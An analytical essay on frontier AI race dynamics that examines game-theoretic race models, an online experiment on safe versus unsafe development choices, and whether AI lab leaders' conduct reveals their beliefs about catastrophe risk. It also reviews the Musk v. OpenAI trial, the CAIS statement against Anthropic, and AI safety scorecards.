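Suppose two labs each face ten release decisions like the earlier one, in which release gains 100 or loses 2,000 and delay is worth 50. Each release has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected utility is −5, and waiting is much better. The careful lab waits every time and gains 500. The careless lab releases every time and has about a 60% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If it does, it gains 1,000, and investors and recruits who judge by results will prefer it, even though it made the worse choice every time.

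In the other 40% of cases, the careless lab causes a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so the careful lab gains no advantage over the careless one. Competition can weed out bad decisions only if the firms that make them end up worse off than their rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger, because a catastrophe at one lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.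 Averaging over two ways of doing the calculation, Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the commercial prize and the rest to the danger that labs impose on one another.

These figures aren't evidence that labs maximise anything. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the model's sensitivity to early arrival so that the labs would choose the assumed speed. Gan does use the model to make one testable prediction, that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence won't slow the race. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that a race halts only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability that would take.

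If labs do keep racing, the race models' prediction will be right, but possibly for the wrong reason. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* stop cutting precautions at s = μ/(en) because they care about disaster. A market that simply rewards the fastest lab would keep pushing precautions down, even below that level, as long as nothing went wrong, whatever the leaders of the surviving labs thought about the risk. Competition is therefore some reason to expect labs to hurry, but almost no reason to assume they have weighed the danger correctly.

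A slowdown wouldn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's training delay in November counts against a model in which every lab races, but if Anthropic was ahead, it fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The as-if defence works only if the modeller picks the model before seeing what the labs do.

### A race for two pounds

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and compare people's choices with the theory. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online. Each person played a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round, without knowing what the other would choose.

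Each round, Safe development moved a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and if they tied, each won 50.

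Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback, which was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything she had earned in the race.

Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 points each. Someone who always chooses Unsafe against an opponent who always chooses Safe has 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 points before the risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 10%, her expected payoff is 0.9 × 121.6, or about 109. The formulas in the paper's supplement give the following expected payoffs for the first player named in each row:

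| Strategies | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

If these were the only two strategies, players who cared only about expected points should always choose Unsafe at 10%. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other's strategy, so neither of two Unsafe players has a reason to switch alone, even though both would earn much more if they both played Safe.

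Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves within a race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe will win by half a step, with a setback risk of under 7%. Her expected payoff is about 103, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. So Always Safe is never an equilibrium when players can mix their moves.

At 90%, the loser of the race can earn more points than the winner. A player who starts Safe and then copies an opponent who always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind, faces no setback risk and earns 16.6 points over nine rounds. The winner's expected payoff is 11.8.

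Fernández Domingos and Han analysed four strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria involve constant Unsafe play. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy, so two such players would never choose Unsafe.

### What the players did

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. On average, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The equilibria implied a fall from 100% at a maximum risk of 60% to 0% at 90%, so the equilibrium model predicted these people's behaviour very poorly.

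The researchers had registered the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance, expecting less Unsafe play at 90%. They added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. That group played Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison. But it also had a different mix of nationalities, and the difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for this and other characteristics.

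Before the race, each participant had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices didn't predict who would play Unsafe. Because the gambles offered only gains, they couldn't measure loss aversion, so this finding isn't evidence against prospect theory.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In a regression that included both players' last moves and their positions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if her opponent had just done so. The association was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allowed some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others. In that analysis, the p-value (the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Part of the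 association may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than a response to the last move.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. The analysis of falling behind was exploratory, not planned in advance. In a full regression that included the participant's first move, people who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe (p = 0.048). In the other full regression, which left out the first move, the p-value was 0.113. Both results apply only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. In a simpler regression that averaged over all situations, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. "Drives" is too strong a word for this evidence, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as causal.

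They also fitted an evolutionary model, in which players occasionally imitate others who earn more. If one strategy earns f₁ and another f₂, the chance that a player using the second switches to the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f₁ − f₂)))

where β measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. The data fitted best with β = 0.01. At that value, a player comparing her strategy with one that earns 50 points more, half the value of the prize, adopts the better one only 62% of the time. A coin toss would give 50%. With β = 2, which the researchers used as a reference point, she would be practically certain to switch.

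The fitted model reproduces the rough pattern across the three groups, but payoffs hardly influence behaviour in it. Players who picked at random among the four strategies would choose Unsafe half the time, close to the observed 56%.

Average rates are also a poor guide to how people decide. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race and found that models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to the risk, the opponent and their own position. A theory could therefore predict the average rate correctly and still be wrong about how every player decides.

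### Why this isn't evidence for prospect theory

If people who fall behind do take more risks, prospect theory could explain it, provided they judge gains and losses relative to their rival's position. But a player who maximises her expected points often has reason to gamble when she is behind, too.

Suppose that after eight rounds of a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, the opponent has chosen Unsafe once and the player never has, so she is half a step behind. If the opponent now chooses Safe and the race ends, another Safe move leaves her with 8.6 points and no share of the prize. An Unsafe move brings a tie and an expected payoff of 56, which she would prefer even if she weren't loss-averse. A player who is comfortably ahead, however, gains only about a point from another Unsafe move and increases her risk of losing over 100. Fudenberg and Koh's profit-maximising firms follow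 the same pattern when the firm behind races and the leader pauses.

Copying an opponent's Unsafe move can be rational for similar reasons, or a player may do it because she resents being taken advantage of. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by telling one group that they start with nothing and can win the prize, and another that they already hold it and can lose it, with the same final payoffs for both. Kahneman and Tversky's question about starting with 1,000 or 2,000 used this design. A difference between the groups would again be evidence against expected utility.

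It is also hard to call any participant's choice a mistake. Participants knew the rules and the setback risk and had passed a comprehension test, but the best move depended on what they expected their opponent to do. The researchers asked about those expectations only in a survey after the race. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, the participants lacked information they needed to find the best response.

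### From online players to lab leaders

The participants were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. They received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2. They made their decisions alone, without a safety team, a board or a written policy, and the computer showed them their exact risk in every round.

The experiment is still relevant despite these differences. Professional traders and elected politicians also depart from expected utility in some experiments, so chief executives may be susceptible to some of the same influences as people online. But we can't infer from small effects in a short game for small sums how large the effects would be at a lab, or even whether they would go in the same direction.

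People have also played a much richer AI race in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that a group of academics has developed since 2019. Players use cards and dice and act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the results support the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The roles are closer to real ones than those in the online experiment, but the game allows so many moves that nobody can calculate a best response to compare with the players' choices. People who play a game about the dangers of AI may also expect it to end badly.

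The online experiment has a more basic limitation, which recruiting actual lab leaders wouldn't fix. As Pham and colleagues point out, a player who finishes behind never faces the setback risk, however many Unsafe moves she has made. She also loses nothing if her opponent has a setback. In the race models, a disaster caused by the winner harms everyone, which is why firms may keep racing towards something they would rather nobody built. To study that problem, an experiment would have to let one player's Unsafe choices wipe out the other player's earnings too.

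## Inferring what lab leaders believe from what they do

Many critics of AI labs infer what lab leaders believe and want from what they do, whereas race modellers assume developers' beliefs and goals and work out their actions from those. Yann LeCun made such an inference on Threads when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he wrote of Anthropic's Dario Amodei: "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'." LeCun thought Amodei must either be dishonest or morally corrupt, or think so highly of himself that he trusted nobody else with the technology.

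The simplest argument of this kind has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A leader who believed that AI might cause a catastrophe would stop building it.
2. This leader is still building it.
3. Therefore, this leader doesn't believe that AI might cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes that the labs are still building AI. The weak premise is that a leader who believed in the danger would stop. To make this prediction about her behaviour, a critic has to assume that she at least roughly maximises expected utility, and has to know what she wants and what she thinks would happen if she stopped.

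People often act against their beliefs. A smoker who lights another cigarette may still believe that smoking causes cancer. A lab leader might sincerely put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and still treat it as zero when deciding, as Tversky and Kahneman found people sometimes do with small probabilities. She may also want to stop development but expect her board to replace her with someone who won't.

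LeCun's version partly allows for differences in aims, since a "morally corrupt" leader could believe in the danger and not care enough about it, but it leaves out a leader who thinks that stopping would achieve very little. It also relies on the word "doomer". According to Fortune (2025), Amodei angrily rejected that label in a July 2025 podcast interview and also denied wanting to control the industry. A critic should check what probability a leader has given for a catastrophe before asking whether she believes her own warnings.

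### How much a release reveals

In the earlier release example (a gain of 100, a loss of 2,000, or 50 for delay), a leader who maximises expected utility will release if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 2.4%. An observer who sees her release can't tell whether she thinks the chance is 2% or one in a million.

Even the 2.4% limit depends on knowing what the leader cares about. If she counts only the company's own losses and puts them at 200, she will release at any chance below 16.7%. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises one critic's view that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do. Such aims and pressures could have this influence even on leaders who fully believe their own warnings.

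The limit rises further if the leader expects a rival to release a similar model anyway. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if her lab releases, and let k be the share of that risk that would remain if it delayed. A catastrophe loses 2,000 whoever causes it, and if there isn't one, the lab that delayed still gets 50. Releasing is worth 100 − 2,100p, as before, while

EU(delay) = 50(1 − kp) − 2,000kp = 50 − 2,050kp

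and release is better when

p < 50 / (2,100 − 2,050k)

| Share of the risk that remains if the lab delays (k) | Release is better if the chance of catastrophe is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 19.6% |
| 95% | 32.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

Suppose a leader puts the chance that a release causes catastrophe (p) at 15% and the chance that a rival releases if she delays (k) at 90%. She expects −215 from releasing and about −227 from delaying, so she releases. An observer who ignored the rival would wrongly conclude that she puts the chance of catastrophe below 2.4%.

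Anthropic has given a reason of this kind. The forum user kouteiheika quotes a passage, written in the company's voice, that calls its decision to press ahead "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. kouteiheika was unimpressed and pointed to the company's work with the US Department of Defense and Palantir.

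Believing that k is high is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, because it removes most of the reason to stop. The belief may also be wrong. A lab that hurries gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so delay might reduce the total risk by more than its leaders think. But a critic who makes this point is arguing that the leaders misjudge their rivals, and they could do that while sincerely believing in the danger.

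Some observers draw the opposite conclusion from the same conduct. Hagy (2023) wrote that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were racing to build a superintelligent AI that shares human interests because they agreed that AI could wipe out humanity.

Continuing to build is still some evidence of disbelief if believers are less likely than disbelievers to do it. Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance that a leader believes in the danger, and thinks 95% of disbelieving leaders would continue. If 80% of believers would also continue, seeing the leader continue should lower the observer's estimate only to 46%. If just 20% of believers would, it should fall to 17%. LeCun's argument is persuasive to people who think hardly any believers would continue, but people who think rivals make stopping pointless have little reason to accept it.

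### Is it the probability or the value?

Watching more choices would help, but choices alone can't fully separate what someone believes from what she values when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world is true. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility. Ramsey tried to avoid the problem by using bets on events that people didn't otherwise care about, but this is hard to do for AI catastrophe because hardly anyone is indifferent to whether it happens.

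Suppose a leader will pay at most $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is an AI catastrophe in the next ten years. If a dollar is worth as much to her after a catastrophe as it is otherwise, she must think the chance is 1%. If a dollar would be worth only a tenth as much after a catastrophe, the same price implies a chance of about 9%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the ticket is worth nothing to her, however likely she thinks the catastrophe is.

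Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how general the problem is. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of two states, and let u(x₁) and u(x₂) be the utilities of what an act brings in each. For any other probabilities q₁ and q₂ above zero,

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) = q₁ × (p₁/q₁)u(x₁) + q₂ × (p₂/q₂)u(x₂)

The two sides are equal for every act, so they rank all acts the same way. On the right-hand side, the person has different beliefs, offset by a change in how much she values outcomes in each state.

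In Baccelli's example, someone is indifferent between getting one prize if an event happens and another if it doesn't, and getting the same prizes the other way round, whatever the prizes are. Her choices fit a probability of one half for the event if she values prizes equally either way, but they would be exactly the same if she gave it a probability of one third and valued prizes twice as much when it happened. Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only on the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state, and no choice between acts can confirm that assumption.

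One way to separate people's beliefs from their values is to ask them what they believe. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, accepts this solution but calls such reports "unsubstantiated". Another way is to study choices that affect which state of the world comes about. Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini held that beliefs and values can be separated only when people have this kind of influence. Baccelli disagrees that it is necessary, but accepts that it is sufficient under some assumptions.

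Labs can influence the chance of a catastrophe because they choose their own safeguards. Suppose a leader would give up at most 21 units for a safeguard that she thinks would lower this chance by one percentage point. She must then value a successful release 2,100 units above a catastrophe. An observer who knows this difference can use her release decisions to put a limit on p, the probability she assigns to a catastrophe. However, safeguards often reduce risk by a proportion, for instance by blocking half of all dangerous requests. A leader who would give up at most 10.5 units to halve the risk might think that the chance is 1% and the difference 2,100 units, or that the chance is 10% and the difference 210 units.

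A critic must also decide which outcomes the leader regards as different. The leader might think a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it, or find it much worse to have caused it herself. Buchak compares several rules for when an interpreter may treat two outcomes as different. Broome would allow it only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would allow it if they differ in a way the person actually desires or wants to avoid. To apply Pettit's rule to a lab leader, the critic must already know a good deal about her mind.

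### Better evidence

A critic can make a stronger case by watching what a leader does as circumstances change. If she continues only because of her rivals, she should slow down when she is far ahead and welcome a rule that makes every lab wait. The leader who put p at 15% and k at 90% expected −215 from releasing and −227 from delaying alone, but she would expect 50 if everyone delayed. If she opposed a rule that she thought would work, competition would not explain her opposition. She would have to think the risk was low, or care about it less than she had implied. She could say that a particular bill was badly drafted or that foreign labs would ignore it, so a critic would need to look at how she responded to several bills.

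Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission came to trial in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied during cross-examination that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If both men were right, Musk wanted control, but he may still have thought AI was dangerous, since someone who trusted only himself with a dangerous technology would behave the same way.

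A leader's choice is more informative when it means giving something up. ArcaMax reports that Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 partly because he thought it was putting commercial success and speed ahead of safety. He would have had less reason to leave if he had seen no danger. But he now runs a rival company, so the move is also consistent with ambition.

Private documents can show what leaders said before they had a product to defend. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email, sent before OpenAI existed, in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The early date makes it harder to claim that he invented this argument about rivals later to excuse his company's conduct.

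That November, Altman emailed Musk a proposal that the new organisation's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Neither email includes a probability of catastrophe, and Altman may have wanted to reassure Musk, a prospective partner. OpenAI has published the email, and it had an interest in choosing which ones to publish.

Witnesses under oath face penalties for lying and have to answer questions they would rather avoid. But lying about a probability is hard to prove, and a witness can give an answer that reveals very little. A lawyer asked Musk why he had used OpenAI's technology to train his own company's AI if he considered OpenAI's model dangerous. He replied that it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. His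 answer does not show how dangerous he thought the model was. Altman's testimony about Musk's motives is even weaker evidence, because Altman was Musk's opponent and was describing someone else's mind. Musk's lawyers also attacked Altman's credibility, citing testimony from former OpenAI figures.

Bets make it expensive to misreport a belief, but money may be worth little after a catastrophe. One solution is to pay the leader in advance. A sceptic gives her $100 now, and she repays $110 in ten years unless there has been a catastrophe. Leaving interest aside, she should accept if she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is above about 9%. A rich executive might not care about $100, though. The leader and the sceptic could also bet on something less drastic, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards by a certain date. Her shares in her company don't reveal how likely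 she thinks extinction is, because every investment would be worthless if nobody survived.

### Disbelief or inconsistency?

A critic who tells a lab leader "you say this is dangerous, but you're building it" may mean that her words and conduct are inconsistent and that she ought to change one of them. This criticism is normative, and it requires neither a claim about what she believes nor a theory of how people behave. Suppose a company publishes a 5% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, accepts the payoffs in the release example, states that it has no close rivals, and releases the model. It has acted against its own figures, whether or not its directors privately believed the 5%.

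When Musk's lawyer raised the danger of extinction, the judge in Musk's case told the lawyer to keep to the matter in dispute. TechRadar reports that she called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite these risks. She didn't claim that he disbelieved his own warnings.

A leader accused of inconsistency can supply a premise that makes her words and conduct compatible, such as a high k, and the disagreement is then about whether that premise is true. A charge of insincerity is harder to answer, because a critic who doubts her word will also doubt the premise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a charge closer to insincerity after Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The change is consistent with Anthropic never having meant its promise,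 but also with the company having meant it and later found it too hard to keep.

### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI.

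According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

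These critics are not claiming that Anthropic's leaders disbelieve their warnings. The complaint about racing is that the company is inconsistent, and the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes a "disconnect" between the company's branding and its conduct. People usually call someone reckless for going ahead despite a known danger, so the word suits leaders who believe the warnings better than leaders who don't. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, accused Anthropic of believing something too readily when he spoke of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

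A charge of inconsistency also suits such a mixed coalition, because people who fear extinction and people who want AI as fast as possible can agree that a company's actions don't match its words, even though they probably disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

The statement is therefore mainly a normative argument, and the objections to inferring disbelief from conduct don't refute it. The phrase "attempt to amass power" is an exception because it attributes a motive. A company that wants to stay ahead for safety's sake looks much like one that wants power, so the signatories would need evidence such as internal documents to show which motive matters more.

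Anthropic had already answered the complaint about racing, in the passage about a calculated bet and in its February argument that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped. If k is high enough, a lab can consistently warn about a technology and build it. But this is a reason to keep up with rivals, and the signatories object to racing to be first. Anthropic could add that only a lab in front can slow down without falling behind, and its policy does promise to delay if it has a clear lead. That reply depends on Anthropic keeping its promise, and the company dropped its earlier promise to pause.

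The premise about rivals doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic trades on its reputation for safety. Judging that charge requires comparing what the company promised with what it did and what it told investors. Anthropic did weaken its pledges in February, but "quietly" is less fair, because it announced the change in a public post. CAIS also complains that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, as Constantin reports. The two claims are consistent, because a technology can be both dangerous and profitable, but investors who heard only about the profits would have been misled.

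According to Constantin, CAIS says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, a complaint that bears more directly on the company's defence. A lab that races only because its rivals won't stop has a strong reason to want strict rules for everyone. If Anthropic opposed provisions that would have restrained its rivals as much as itself, its explanation for staying at the frontier would be much harder to accept.

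## Scorecards, lists of biases and outside reviews

The signatories who called Anthropic unsafe compared the company's conduct with its own words. Other evaluators use an outside standard, such as a list of good practices, a theory of rational choice or a rule about how much evidence a conclusion needs. We can check whether an evaluator has mistaken a norm for a description by asking what standard she uses, whether she claims to describe how the lab actually decides, and what observations support that claim.

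### How a lab gets a C+

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave them evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

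Anthropic came first. It received a C+ for risk assessment, B− for current harms, B− for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. These letters average 2.55 on the American scale, where a C+ counts as 2.3 and a B as 3.0. The published score is 2.66, presumably because the institute averaged the exact figures, which the letters round down. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+, although 2.66 is much closer to a B− (2.7). OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute printed as a C in its results table and as a C+ in the text. If one expert had given OpenAI a B instead of a C in a single area, its score would probably have been high enough for a clear C+.

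The governance grade mixes policy and conduct. Institute staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, giving zero wherever they found no information. The experts also read a description of each company's legal structure and a record of what had happened to employees who spoke up.

| Company | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Record given to the experts | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
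| Anthropic | 5.7 | No publicly reported retaliation since the summer 2025 edition | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | An engineer's claim that Google dismissed him for protesting against military work, which Google disputes | C− |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Fired an executive, citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed a planned erotica feature | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | Enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, who faces $50,000 for each breach | D+ |
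| DeepSeek | 0.0 | No reported incidents | F |

Google's policy scored almost as well as Anthropic's, but Google's governance grade was much lower. Some of the experts marked companies down for not following their policies, but the companies' legal structures also differ. Outsiders can't work out how much of the gap comes from conduct, because the individual grades are confidential and each expert chose their own weights. DeepSeek's clean record is also hard to interpret, because outsiders may not hear complaints about a company that has no known channel for making them.

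Grades in other areas distinguish better between a company's documents and its results. xAI has published a safety framework and got a D for it, but got an F for current harms. Alibaba Cloud has no framework and got a D− in that area, but got a C− for current harms. But the current harms grade depends heavily on how models behave in standard tests, which doesn't show how the company decided to release them.

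The experts grade labs against their own view of responsible practice, parts of which are open to dispute. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A lab could refuse to endorse the call because it expects the benefits of developing superintelligence to exceed the harm, and still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. A low grade is therefore a criticism of a lab's practices and doesn't show that the lab chose irrationally.

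Most of the grades don't imply anything about how a lab makes decisions. But the Future of Life Institute also makes a descriptive claim, that leaders' reassuring words at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from what the companies do commercially and politically, which makes commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence includes OpenAI's opposition to a California safety law, which shows a gap between talk and lobbying but reveals much less about what happens inside the company before a release. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and that it struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

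Disclosure can count against a company. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. This is evidence of how a lab ordered its decisions, and the institute criticised OpenAI for that order. No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so any that did the same escaped that criticism.

### Marks for promises

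In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work with SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They rated only the documents, scoring each on 65 criteria, from 0% if it didn't mention a practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, an average of 34%.

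That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", because a vague commitment makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a figure, an outsider can't compare a lab's risk estimate with the lab's own limit, as one can with the 2.4% in the release example.

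SaferAI does not claim that its scores describe what companies do. The scores would underrate a lab with good practices but little documentation and overrate one that ignores its own framework. They also don't measure whether a commitment is any good. A company gets credit for defining a threshold clearly even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, but left the scoring to its own experts. They gave Anthropic a B−, which sounds far better than SaferAI's 34%. They also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI had put Meta ahead by 21% to 20%. Some of these differences may reflect real changes, because companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime. SaferAI's paper rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause, and SaferAI updated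 its online ratings in July 2026. But two graders can also give much the same document a B− and 34% if one compares it with other AI companies' frameworks and the other with what a nuclear operator would have to write.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this and gives the reasons for every score, so a suspicious reader can check them.

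### Did the companies keep their word?

An outsider can use a lab's safety framework to forecast its decisions only if the lab tends to follow it. Stelling and colleagues checked an easily verified promise that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which was to publish such frameworks. Of the 18 companies the paper lists, 12 had done so and six, including Mistral and Inflection AI, had not. Mistral still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026.

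This is evidence of what the labs did, but it doesn't show that a lab has a two-thirds chance of keeping any given promise, because publishing a document is easy compared with holding back a product. The twelve companies that published may also have broken promises in those documents. xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

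Counting broken promises also misses promises that companies withdraw. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out, so xAI never broke a final rule on this point. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anyone calculating how often labs keep their promises has to decide whether a promise counts as kept if the lab rewrites it before it becomes hard to keep.

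A record of kept promises is still the best of these measures for forecasting, but it doesn't show why a lab kept them unless keeping some of them required a sacrifice. California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, may eventually reveal such cases.

### Biases found somewhere else

Psychologists instead judge decisions against a standard of accurate judgement and rational choice. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) note that researchers have named more than 200 biases. Roy-Stang and Davies started from published lists, kept the biases that seemed relevant to AI safety, and dropped those with weaker evidence or no good example. They then described how each remaining bias might affect developers, policymakers and the public.

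The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people may underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody can remember one, and that people who keep reading headlines about AI doom may overestimate the danger. Both are plausible, but since the bias can push an estimate either way, an observer can't use it to work out which way it has pushed the leaders of a particular lab.

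Their study reviews other people's research, and they didn't observe anyone at a lab. They say "may" and "could" throughout, and propose experiments to find out whether the biases apply. Some of those experiments wouldn't settle the question for labs either. One would ask participants how they first and most recently heard about advanced AI, then test whether those occasions predict their present opinion of it. A result from the general public might not hold for specialists who read about AI every day.

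Other candidate biases have strong experimental support in psychology. A review of 208 experiments found that people come to like things more through repeated exposure, so developers might grow to trust a model simply because they work with it. People tend to believe they are less at risk of misfortune than their peers, so each lab might think its own models are safer than its rivals'. Software teams seem prone to persist with failing approaches, which is probably the finding closest to life at an AI lab. But this research is older than the labs, so their staff can't have been among the people studied.

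A critic can't conclude that lab leaders underestimate the risk just because people in general are overoptimistic, and a modeller can't just assume that lab leaders estimate it correctly. The critic has somewhat more evidence, because a bias that appears in many experiments is a reason to look for it elsewhere. But the professional traders described earlier showed a stronger version of the students' pattern, while groups avoided some mistakes that individuals made, so neither the presence nor the size of a bias carries over reliably. If five labs each believe that they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but this doesn't show which ones.

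Biases can also work against each other. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, but optimism halves the leaders' estimate and vivid stories about rogue AI triple it. Their final estimate is 3%, which is above the limit of about 2.4% in the release example, so they delay even though the evidence favored release. A critic who knew only about the optimism would have predicted a reckless release.

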